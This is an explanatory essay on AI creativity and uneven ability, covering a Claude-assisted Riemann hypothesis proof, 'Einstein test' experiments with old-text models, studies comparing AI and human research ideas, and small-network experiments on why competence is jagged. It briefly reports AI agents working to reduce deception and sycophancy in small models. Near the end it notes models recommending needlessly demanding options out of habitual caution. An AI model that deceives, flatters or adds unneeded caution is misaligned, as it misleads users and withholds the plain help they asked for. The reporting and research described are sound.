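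Some evidence supports this division of labor. Alpöge says he is not well versed in automorphic forms, the field on which the proof rests, so a chain of theta lifts would not have been an obvious idea for him to have alone. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought it clear that Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Strogatz compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

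But nobody outside Anthropic can check the details, because Alpöge has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used. How much Claude contributed could depend heavily on the wording of a single prompt. If Alpöge asked how the length of the chain should grow with X, he had already supplied the surprising idea that it should grow at all, and Claude only had to work out the rate. If he asked for any way to imitate multiplicity, Claude did much more. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he released the proof the day after the company went public. On the other hand, giving away credit for the decisive step in the most famous problem in the field clearly goes against his interest as a mathematician.

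### The case that these are creative leaps

One reason to call the proof a leap is that experts had tried and failed for so long to find one. Last February, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveyed 165 years of work on the problem, with approaches ranging from classical analysis to modern geometry and physics. In March, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said one reason mathematicians valued the problem so highly was that they were "pretty sure" a solution would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas.

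Tao's remark is useful because he made it before anyone knew the answer, so he couldn't have fitted the standard to the result. The proof comes closest to his second option. Rubinstein describes how it unexpectedly links the distribution of primes to theta functions, elliptic curves and complex multiplication, a special symmetry of some elliptic curves. Some connection was already known, since Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper, but his use of it had not led anyone to a proof.

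The proof also came much earlier than expected. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Tao said in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. When asked, a version of Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. This is another sign of jagged ability, since a model from the same family that helped find the proof gave a confidently wrong forecast of whether one would soon appear.

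Forecasts are imperfect evidence of originality, though, because they depend on guesses about both how hard the problem is and how fast AI will improve. The forecasters may have been right that the proof needed a remarkable idea but wrong about AI. Or they may have judged AI correctly but overestimated the problem, which could have been solved with existing mathematics.

A second proof may help decide between these explanations. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete manuscript of about 940 pages. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Its approach is completely different from Claude's. If it holds up, a single determined person was able to prove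 the Riemann hypothesis, so the long failure of experts is weaker evidence that Claude's idea was exceptional.

Another test of an idea's depth is how far it extends beyond its original problem. Alpöge and Claude's method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Keating considers "vastly more important". On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of two more classes of number systems, with a formal proof that assumes three outside theorems. The method would probably not have extended so quickly if it were a trick that only happened to fit one inequality.

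### Search and checking

However, the systems may simply be searching on a vast scale. Because Lean filters out faulty proofs, only one attempt has to succeed. If a model had one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof on each independent attempt, 30,000 attempts would produce at least one proof about 95% of the time, and the public would see only the success.

Getting an invalid proof past the checker is hard. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program in Lean, the kernel, tests every inference against basic axioms. The kernel has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The checker must also test the right statement. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, for the Riemann proof, two independent tools confirmed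 that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard version in Lean's mathematical library.

Still, blind search can't explain a proof like this. Suppose each of Rubinstein's 15 steps required choosing among 1,000 possible moves, and a searcher could judge only the finished argument. The searcher would face 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. If the searcher could recognize each right move when it tried it, 15,000 tries would be enough.

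Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer, and most valid steps don't. Alpöge and Claude had to judge that themselves. Judging well which unproved ideas deserve more work is a large part of what people call mathematical creativity, so the objection about search doesn't rule out creativity here.

Checking also limits how far the finding generalizes, because mathematics is one of the checkable subjects where AI is strongest. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. An original idea in number theory is no less original because Lean can check the result, but it gives little reason to expect equally good ideas in fields where it can take years to discover that an idea is bad.

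### Asking and understanding

In every case described here, a person or a company set the task. Hassabis thinks this leaves out the hardest part of science, which is finding the right question. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist, agrees in HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. He says machines are much better at solving problems than at posing them, that the questions they now raise are not very important, and that posing problems takes more creativity than solving them.

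Asking and answering are harder to separate inside a long proof, which requires guessing intermediate statements that nobody has written down and then trying to prove them. The length of the theta chain was one such guess. But these guesses all serve the goal of proving the final theorem, and can be judged by whether they help. Riemann had no such theorem to aim at when he decided that the position of the zeros was worth a conjecture.

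Claude's summer result comes a little closer to what Hassabis and Yau have in mind. Nobody had asked for the improved bound, which was a by-product of a failed attempt, and Claude had to recognize that it was worth writing up. Human mathematicians then worked out how it related to earlier research. Noticing a publishable result goes beyond answering the question in the prompt, though it is modest compared with posing a question that occupies a field for 167 years.

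Many mathematicians also object that a solution is only a means to an end. Maynard said that hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis and that "we really wanted to know why it was true". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the release did not answer this question at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The New Indian Express' opinion column *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as comparing such work to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. The column also cites a 1994 essay by William Thurston, another Fields medalist, who argued that mathematicians should measure success by whether their work helps people think more clearly.

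These complaints were strongest when the proof existed only as 17 million lines of code. By November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut it to about 76,000 lines and had also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Many outlets repeated Alpöge's statement that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days after the announcement he said he had been joking, as Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports.

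Several accounts of the proof in ordinary mathematical language now exist, though AI did much of the writing, and even Holtz had help from ChatGPT. Slijepčević estimates that a professional mathematician would need several years to check the whole argument by hand. He believes a short, elegant proof exists, and he hopes to find it by using an idea from the existing proof to fill the gap in one of several nearly complete ones. If that works, it will be good evidence that Claude and Alpöge's proof contained a concept other people could use. Mathematicians may then value that concept more than the theorem.

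### Failures and sources that nobody can see

AI's mathematical successes in 2026 are public, but its failures mostly aren't. OpenAI released 706 results in October, which would suggest a much higher success rate if the model tried 1,000 problems than if it tried 100,000. In September the company gave its model a number of problems and made headlines with Navier–Stokes. Claude's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer is public, but Anthropic had something to publish only because the attempt led to another result. A list of solved problems therefore can't show how often AI systems have good mathematical ideas, or which kinds of problem they still can't solve. Companies could fix much of this by publishing their target problems and computing budgets before they start.

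It is also hard to know what the models had already read. The code of the Riemann proof contained no mention of Tadić or Muić, and their role became clear only when people who knew the field interpreted the code. Slijepčević, who works in the same country, had good reason to notice and mention their contribution. The proof may also contain ideas borrowed from other authors whose colleagues have not read it yet. Conrad says that Masullo avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without giving him credit. Even a step that no expert recognizes may come from an obscure paper in the training data.

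## Controlled tests of originality

Researchers can get around the secrecy of frontier models' training data by training a new model only on text written before a discovery and seeing whether the model makes that discovery itself. Demis Hassabis proposed relativity as the target, so people often call this the Einstein test.

### Two versions of the Einstein test

In January 2025 Hassabis asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he proposed training a model on nothing later than 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Business Chief quotes him as saying that today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that". In another version, described in July in 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), the data stops at 1901 and the target is special relativity,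 which Einstein published in 1905.

Special relativity resolved a conflict that was already in print. In Newton's mechanics speeds add, so a ball thrown forward at 20 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h travels at 120 km/h relative to the ground. Maxwell's equations give light a single fixed speed, and the Michelson–Morley experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein kept the fixed speed of light and gave up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

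General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, had much less data behind it. But by 1911 Einstein had already published his first steps toward it, special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. A model with the 1911 cutoff would therefore start with both ideas, while a model with the 1901 cutoff would have to come up with them itself.

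The design has an advantage over open problems in mathematics because testers know what a correct answer looks like and can search the training data for it. The target, special relativity, is also transformational in Boden's sense because it drops a rule that physicists had taken for granted.

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) borrows a diagram from one of Einstein's letters, in which discovery runs from experience to axioms by an intuitive jump, and from axioms to testable consequences by logic. Zahavy predicts that language models will fail at the jump. He grants that a model could plausibly do the logic if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it lacks a mechanism for abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for what one has seen. He argues that statistical learning can't replace abduction because Einstein had too few observations to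 learn general relativity from.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it suggests how to divide the test. Researchers could give one model trained only on old text Einstein's assumptions and ask it to derive the consequences, and give another only the puzzling observations. If the first succeeded and the second failed, that would support Zahavy's account. If both failed, the models might just be bad at physics.

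### Why the test is hard to run

Old text is scarce. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 to train a model called TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), whereas modern models commonly train on many trillions. Nearly 98% of the collection comes from one set of digitized Harvard library books, and only 70 million tokens come from the Royal Society's scientific papers. An English collection also misses much of the relevant physics, since Einstein and Planck published in German.

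The training text also contains transcription errors. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. AI transcription was more accurate, but it didn't solve the problem because it sometimes inserted modern facts.

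Later knowledge can also get in when a library records the wrong date for a book or an old book carries a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered for these, but knowledge of the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany still got into talkie. Training a model to hold a conversation creates another leak if a modern model supplies or grades the answers. After Claude graded its replies, an early version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those in internet articles. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by accepting an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from an old source passage.

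To look for leaks, both teams measured how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. For talkie, surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoff in other old-text models, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat. So most of what came later is missing from the old-text models. But a single textbook page on relativity in the training data could be enough to spoil the Einstein test, and it would hardly change an average over thousands of events.

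The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. The question of whether time might pass differently for a moving observer already contains most of special relativity. A question about the missing ether wind reveals less, but it still directs the model to the right anomaly, and choosing that anomaly was part of the achievement. An open request to improve physics reveals little, but the model may then write about something else.

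Almost no person would pass such a test either. Suppose that one in a thousand physicists of 1905 would have found special relativity on their own. A model with that chance on each attempt would fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Failure therefore can't show that a model is less creative than physicists in general. Running the model a million times would make success more likely, but then somebody would have to find the good answer, and a judge who already knows relativity has an advantage that Einstein's contemporaries lacked.

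### What the old-text models did

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the test. For a project named Machina Mirabilis, he trained a model called GPT-1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarizes a *Nature* report on the results. Hla described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, a starting point for general relativity.

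The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop the thought. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. A reader who knows about photons will also notice a lucky phrase about pulses and overlook the phrases that led nowhere.

Hla's elevator hint gave the model part of what Zahavy calls the jump, but the model still did not reach the theory. That points to a general weakness in physics rather than an inability to form new axioms. Scores on ordinary school science questions support this reading. Luo and colleagues tested several models on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI), where guessing among four options would score about 25%.

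| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions are unfair to a model whose training data ends in 1900, because they rely on later knowledge. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on the harder set had no serious chance of discovering relativity.

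Problems with GPT-1900's training data would have made a success hard to interpret too. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900, which is why a stricter version exists. According to the card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the foundation for the physics models had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. That period includes Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 paper, which contains much of the mathematics of special relativity.

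Levine and colleagues ran a test that was easier to grade. They gave old-text models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries per problem. The old-text models did far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. The best result came from talkie, which was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus. This required applying the idea that decoding reverses encoding in a notation the model had presumably never seen. It is real generalization beyond the training data, but a small step, since the decoder differs from the example by only one character.

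When asked about the year 2026, talkie was less impressive. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes its prediction that steamships would link London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about half that time in 1930, so the model had probably picked up the figure from older books.

Nobody seems to have run the Einstein test adequately for either date. Levine and colleagues say such models could eventually answer Hassabis's question. They estimated they could gather more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and hoped to release a smaller model last summer as a step toward it. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Even a model as capable as the original ChatGPT would be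 a weak candidate for the test, because AI models have become more capable since 2022.

### Hiding the answer from a modern model

It would be much easier to test a frontier model while keeping it from using what it knows. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably. Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites famous scientific ideas as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model has to reconstruct the idea instead of recalling its name.

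*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such a disguise can matter. The study gave an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations in each of five cases and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the accepted picture. For relativity, the rivals were Einstein's account and Lorentz's, which kept the ether. Three cases came from history, and the researchers invented the other two. The model judged each case twelve times with the real names and twelve times with every name replaced.

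| Case | Real names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

With the names removed, the model did no better than chance. Without relativity, its score would have been lower, at about 17 right out of 48. The model still did well on relativity because the theory's central formula contains the expression 1/√(1 − v²), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and a model that has read physics textbooks recognizes it whatever the symbols are called. This is a particular problem for the Einstein test, because relativity is the discovery everyone wants to use and renaming its terms doesn't hide it. The model was small and there were few cases, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a frontier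 model would judge the other discoveries.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that testers use discoveries too recent to be in a model's training data. This lets them test a modern model at full strength. This year's mathematical discoveries provided a similar test because the proofs did not exist beforehand. The supply of such tests is limited, though, because each discovery is useful only until the next model is trained on it.

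### Questions that later research took up

Hassabis puts more weight on asking the right question than on answering it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tries to measure how well AI systems ask such questions in astronomy. A system proposes research questions as if it were working in a chosen past year, and the researchers then check later papers to see whether astronomers worked on those questions, answered them, or overturned an assumption behind them.

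GPT-4.1, the underlying model, was trained on papers up to June 2024. Its questions did not get worse when the chosen year moved past that date, as they should have if it were relying on memories of later papers. In every period, later papers engaged with 92% to 98% of the simplest system's questions, but those questions scored only about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity. Later papers will always address a question as broad as how galaxies form, but they will seldom settle it.

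Another system started from pairs of published abstracts that were in tension. Later research overturned the assumptions behind 20 of its questions, spread over all four starting years, compared with 2 of the 200 questions from the simple system. This is a much better sign of good questions, and it came from telling the model where to look. People designed the search for tensions, so they supplied part of the skill that Hassabis has in mind. The model may also have picked up hints for the last period from some early-2024 papers.

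### Research ideas before and after the work

An experimenter can test a model's originality by comparing its ideas with those of working scientists. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford had 49 researchers in language technology each write a proposal. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written each, and 79 experts reviewed them.

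The experts rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The difference is a bit less than half a standard deviation of the ratings, so many human ideas still scored above the typical AI idea. The human participants may also have kept their best ideas for their own research.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested whether ideas that look good as proposals still look good once they are carried out. The researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each of them an AI or a human idea. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI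 ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

So some of the ideas in the first study seemed novel only as written proposals. A reviewer can't tell from a proposal whether the method works or whether a simpler one would do just as well. The second study is small, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, but the study's design remains the best available. Anyone who compares AI and human ideas only by having people read them will probably overrate the AI.

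Newer systems can carry out the work themselves. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

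Unlike the 2024 proposals, these ideas were actually tested. The result shows that AI agents can now produce research methods that work better than those experts suggest, at least when the agents have a score to measure their progress. A score lets an agent try many methods and keep the best one, much as Lean lets a mathematician reject bad proofs. The result is weaker evidence of originality, because the best method may be a careful adjustment of a known one, and someone had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them.

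### Choosing between proposals

Scientists usually have to decide what is worth trying before they have any results. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026). Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and judged which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

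With 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 agreements, while random guessing would average 46. Random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. The test is therefore weak evidence that the best model had any judgment. The evidence that it fell short of the human estimate is stronger, although even people disagreed with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Expert preferences also don't necessarily show what will work. The Stanford experts preferred the AI proposals at first, but no longer did once the proposals had been carried out.

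Newer models did not improve on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two of them scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. A score would have to fall to around 40% before bad luck became an unlikely explanation, so a below-chance score does not necessarily mean that a model has reliably bad taste. But models of this generation can get nearly the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, so if general ability brought research judgment with it, some sign of that judgment should have appeared.

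The two August studies suggest that AI agents find good ideas mainly by testing them. This works well where tests are quick, but in a field where each experiment takes a year, an agent that can't tell a promising proposal from a poor one will waste most of its attempts.

### Many ideas, little variety

Testing many ideas helps only if they differ. In a 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had the AI system generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic, then used software to remove those too similar in meaning to an earlier one. About 200 per topic remained, or 5%. The number of distinct ideas leveled off as the system generated more, so another 4,000 would have added few.

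Different models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." Someone who finds one chatbot unoriginal may not get much more originality from another company's.

People who borrow ideas from a model also produce more similar work. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the assisted stories more creative, with the largest gains for the less creative writers, but those stories also resembled one another more.

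The lack of variety depends partly on the prompt. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch, compared GPT-4's ideas for new consumer products with those of groups of people. With ordinary prompts, the model's ideas were less diverse. When the prompt told it to list ideas first and then revise them to be bolder and more different, its ideas were almost as diverse as those of the human groups.

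Low variety doesn't rule out a creative leap, since a leap takes only one unusual idea. But it makes leaps less likely in a given number of attempts, because most attempts resemble earlier ones. These studies all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may produce more varied ideas.

### ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4, its test of invention, in the first quarter of 2027. The test targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation and note that no official release material existed when they wrote. ARC Prize does not seem to have published example tasks or a scoring rule since.

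Scoring will be the difficult part of testing invention. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers knew how to win every game, so a program could keep score. But an invention task with a known best answer only requires a model to find what somebody has already invented. Without a known answer, designers need another way to recognize a good new idea. They could measure whether an invention works, as Chen and colleagues did with alignment methods, but that rewards improvement whether or not the idea behind it is new. Human judges could rate novelty, but they might be impressed by ideas that fail in practice. The TASTE results suggest that designers shouldn't leave the judging to a model.

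## Experiments and theories about the causes

Researchers can look for the cause of a failure in a small model they train themselves, because they know how often each kind of example appeared in training and can retrain the model with one thing changed. Outsiders can't do either of these with a frontier model.

Researchers have proposed four main causes of jaggedness: gaps in the training data, surface features of a question that outweigh its purpose, extra training in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and competition between skills during training.

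### A network that fails the easiest puzzles

The 15 puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one gap on a four-by-four grid. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, turned this puzzle into a tiny language, in which a complete game is one sentence:

1. The first sixteen tokens give the starting board, one for each square, including the gap.
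2. Every later token is a move and names the tile that slides into the gap.
3. A period marks the end of the game.

If only tile 15 is out of place, for example, the sentence consists of the sixteen board tokens, then "15", then a period.

Bhatia chose a million random starting boards, used an ordinary solving program to work out the moves for each, and trained a network on the resulting sentences. The network has the same general design as ChatGPT but was trained on no other text and was not given the rules. Before training, most of its moves were physically impossible. Afterward it solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them its moves exactly matched the solving program's.

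Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the test boards were new. The network must have learned something general about how the solving program plays.

Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, the network made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same on a board that was already solved, where the right answer was just a period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so running it again would seldom have helped.

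The cause is the set of training boards. Almost all random boards are well scrambled, and most need at least 30 moves to solve. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million random boards used for training probably included none. The network plays almost perfectly in the range where it had many examples, but its accuracy drops sharply on easier boards.

Every training game passes through a nearly solved board just before its last move, so in one sense the network had been trained on such boards a million times. But those boards came at the end of long games, and the network had to work out the position from the moves. It had probably never been given one spelled out at the start of a sentence. Its skill with these positions at the end of a game did not carry over when they were presented this way.

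In its simplest form, the coverage explanation is that a model does well where training examples are plentiful and badly where they are scarce, however easy the task looks to people. If this is right, error rates should depend on how rare the training examples are, not how difficult the task is, and adding the missing examples should remove the errors.

Adding more training examples of the kind being tested is not always the best remedy, though. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows this with a small network that had to follow chains of steps.

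The 2026 paper describes training that rewarded the network only for a correct final answer. The network did better on the longest chains when its training included short ones, even though the test contained only long ones. A network early in training probably almost never completes a long chain by luck, so without short chains it has few successes to learn from.

For frontier models, the evidence on training-data coverage is indirect. In the spring they mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout, and The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 began tracking a progress bar in a game that had none. Patterns learned from familiar games would explain these errors, but nobody outside the companies can count the games in the training data.

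### A task built in two layers

Gaps in the training data can't explain every failure, even in a tiny network. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained networks on an invented game that requires two calculations, one of which builds on the other.

Each board places four amounts, of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 units, into five slots, and the lower layer consists of the sum in each slot. Only the first slot's sum affects what happens next. It counts as low if it is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and middle otherwise.

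The upper layer is a switch. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a middle board leaves it alone. The switch determines the chances for the next board:

| Switch | Next board low | Next board middle | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose the first slot receives 9, 9 and 8. The sum is 26, so the switch turns on. If the next sum is 15, the switch stays on, and a high board is most likely to follow. If the 15 had come after a low board, another low board would be most likely. A network therefore has to combine the current sum with what happened earlier.

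Tsiokos trained networks only to predict the next category, then used a probe to test what they had learned about the sums. A probe is a simple program that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers. After training, the probe could read the first slot's sum on 97–98% of new boards, but its success on the other four slots fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10%. In another version of the game, where any slot could matter, all five sums became readable. The networks thus learned the lower layer unevenly, according to which parts of it the upper layer depended on.

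The predictions were excellent on average, but on the worst histories Tsiokos constructed, they were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute errors in the three probabilities. The two rows of the table differ by exactly 0.25, so in those cases the network predicted roughly as if the switch were in the wrong position.

This happens partly because long runs of middle boards are rare. A middle board comes up with probability 1/4, so eight in a row occur about once in 65,536 tries, and a network gets little practice at remembering the switch for that long. In a later study that added such runs to the training, errors on long histories were smaller, but none of the nine networks trained on prediction alone met all of Tsiokos's criteria.

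Errors on individual boards clustered near the cutoffs. Across three networks, 433 of 473 misread boards had a first-slot sum of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, although fewer than 4% of all boards do. The other 40 had sums of 9 or 10. Training on more boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the problem.

Three further comparisons kept the training examples the same, so differences in coverage can't explain their results:

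- **How the sums reached the network.** Tsiokos supplied three networks with the exact sums. When every possible sum had its own input, they misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. When the sums arrived as ordinary numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
- **Whether the prediction could use them.** Some networks learned to report the sums, mostly correctly, but had no connection from that report to the prediction. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. With a connection, the figures fell to 117, 43 and 39.
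- **Whether they survived more training.** Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single update, they got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 sequences right. Blocking the part of the update that came from the prediction kept every sequence correct.

A network can contain the information it needs and still answer wrongly. This limits what a probe can show about a larger model, because a fact that the probe can read may have no effect on the model's answer.

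Tsiokos looked more closely at 162 histories and found errors above the chosen limit in 42. Twenty of these involved a misread board and three a problem with carrying information forward, but Tsiokos could not explain the other 19. Some networks failed even with exact sums. The experiment covers only one kind of task, with networks of about 40,000 weights and three runs per condition. Tsiokos also developed the broader theory that inspired the experiment, so a repetition by someone else would be valuable.

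### Surface cues that outweigh the goal

The car-wash question is a natural test of the idea that a prominent detail can outweigh the purpose of a question. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this effect salience bias. According to *BrainBench* (2026), models have learned from a vast number of examples that walking is usually the sensible choice when a destination is nearby. They have also learned that a car has to be at the car wash, but the common pattern overrides that knowledge.

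The Yale Review describes an older case, a network that judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors often included one when photographing malignant lesions. The ruler helped the network classify its training pictures, even though it isn't medical evidence of cancer.

To measure how much such a cue counts, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined seven models whose weights are public. This let them read off the exact probability of each answer and calculate a score:

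score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favors walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in two situations, a trip to wash the car and a trip to a coffee shop. If the purpose decided the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it followed nearly the same curve as the coffee-shop score, only lower:

car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score − a fixed amount

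The need to bring the car thus counted in favor of driving, but at short distances the preference for walking outweighed it. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 meters and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving because it had only a weak preference for walking, with a score of 0.9 for coffee 10 meters away. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, enough to keep them below zero. It handled the purpose no differently from the other models, but on the original question alone it would have seemed to understand it.

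Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the purpose with other wording and compared the effects. Distance mattered 8.7 to 38 times as much as purpose when the new wording contradicted the old, but only 1.2 to 19 times as much when it was neutral. Because the ratio depends so heavily on the replacement wording, they base their conclusions on the distance curves.

For models whose probabilities it couldn't see, the team wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, someone moving a couch needs a vehicle, while someone moving a lamp can carry it. A model that takes the purpose into account should choose the more demanding option only in the first case.

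| Model | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered every question where the constraint applied, but in nearly a fifth of the cases where it didn't apply, the model answered as if it did. All ten models tested chose the unnecessary option more often than they missed a necessary one. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same raters' judgments determined which questions stayed in the test.

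The surface-cue explanation predicts that models will err toward the obvious shortcut. This fits the results on questions where an object has to be at the destination, which the models answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more on other kinds. In a separate test of 14 models, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue grew weaker. But the explanation does not account for mistakes in the other direction, such as recommending a van to move a lamp. Those look more like the result of habitual caution, or of overgeneralizing from trick questions.

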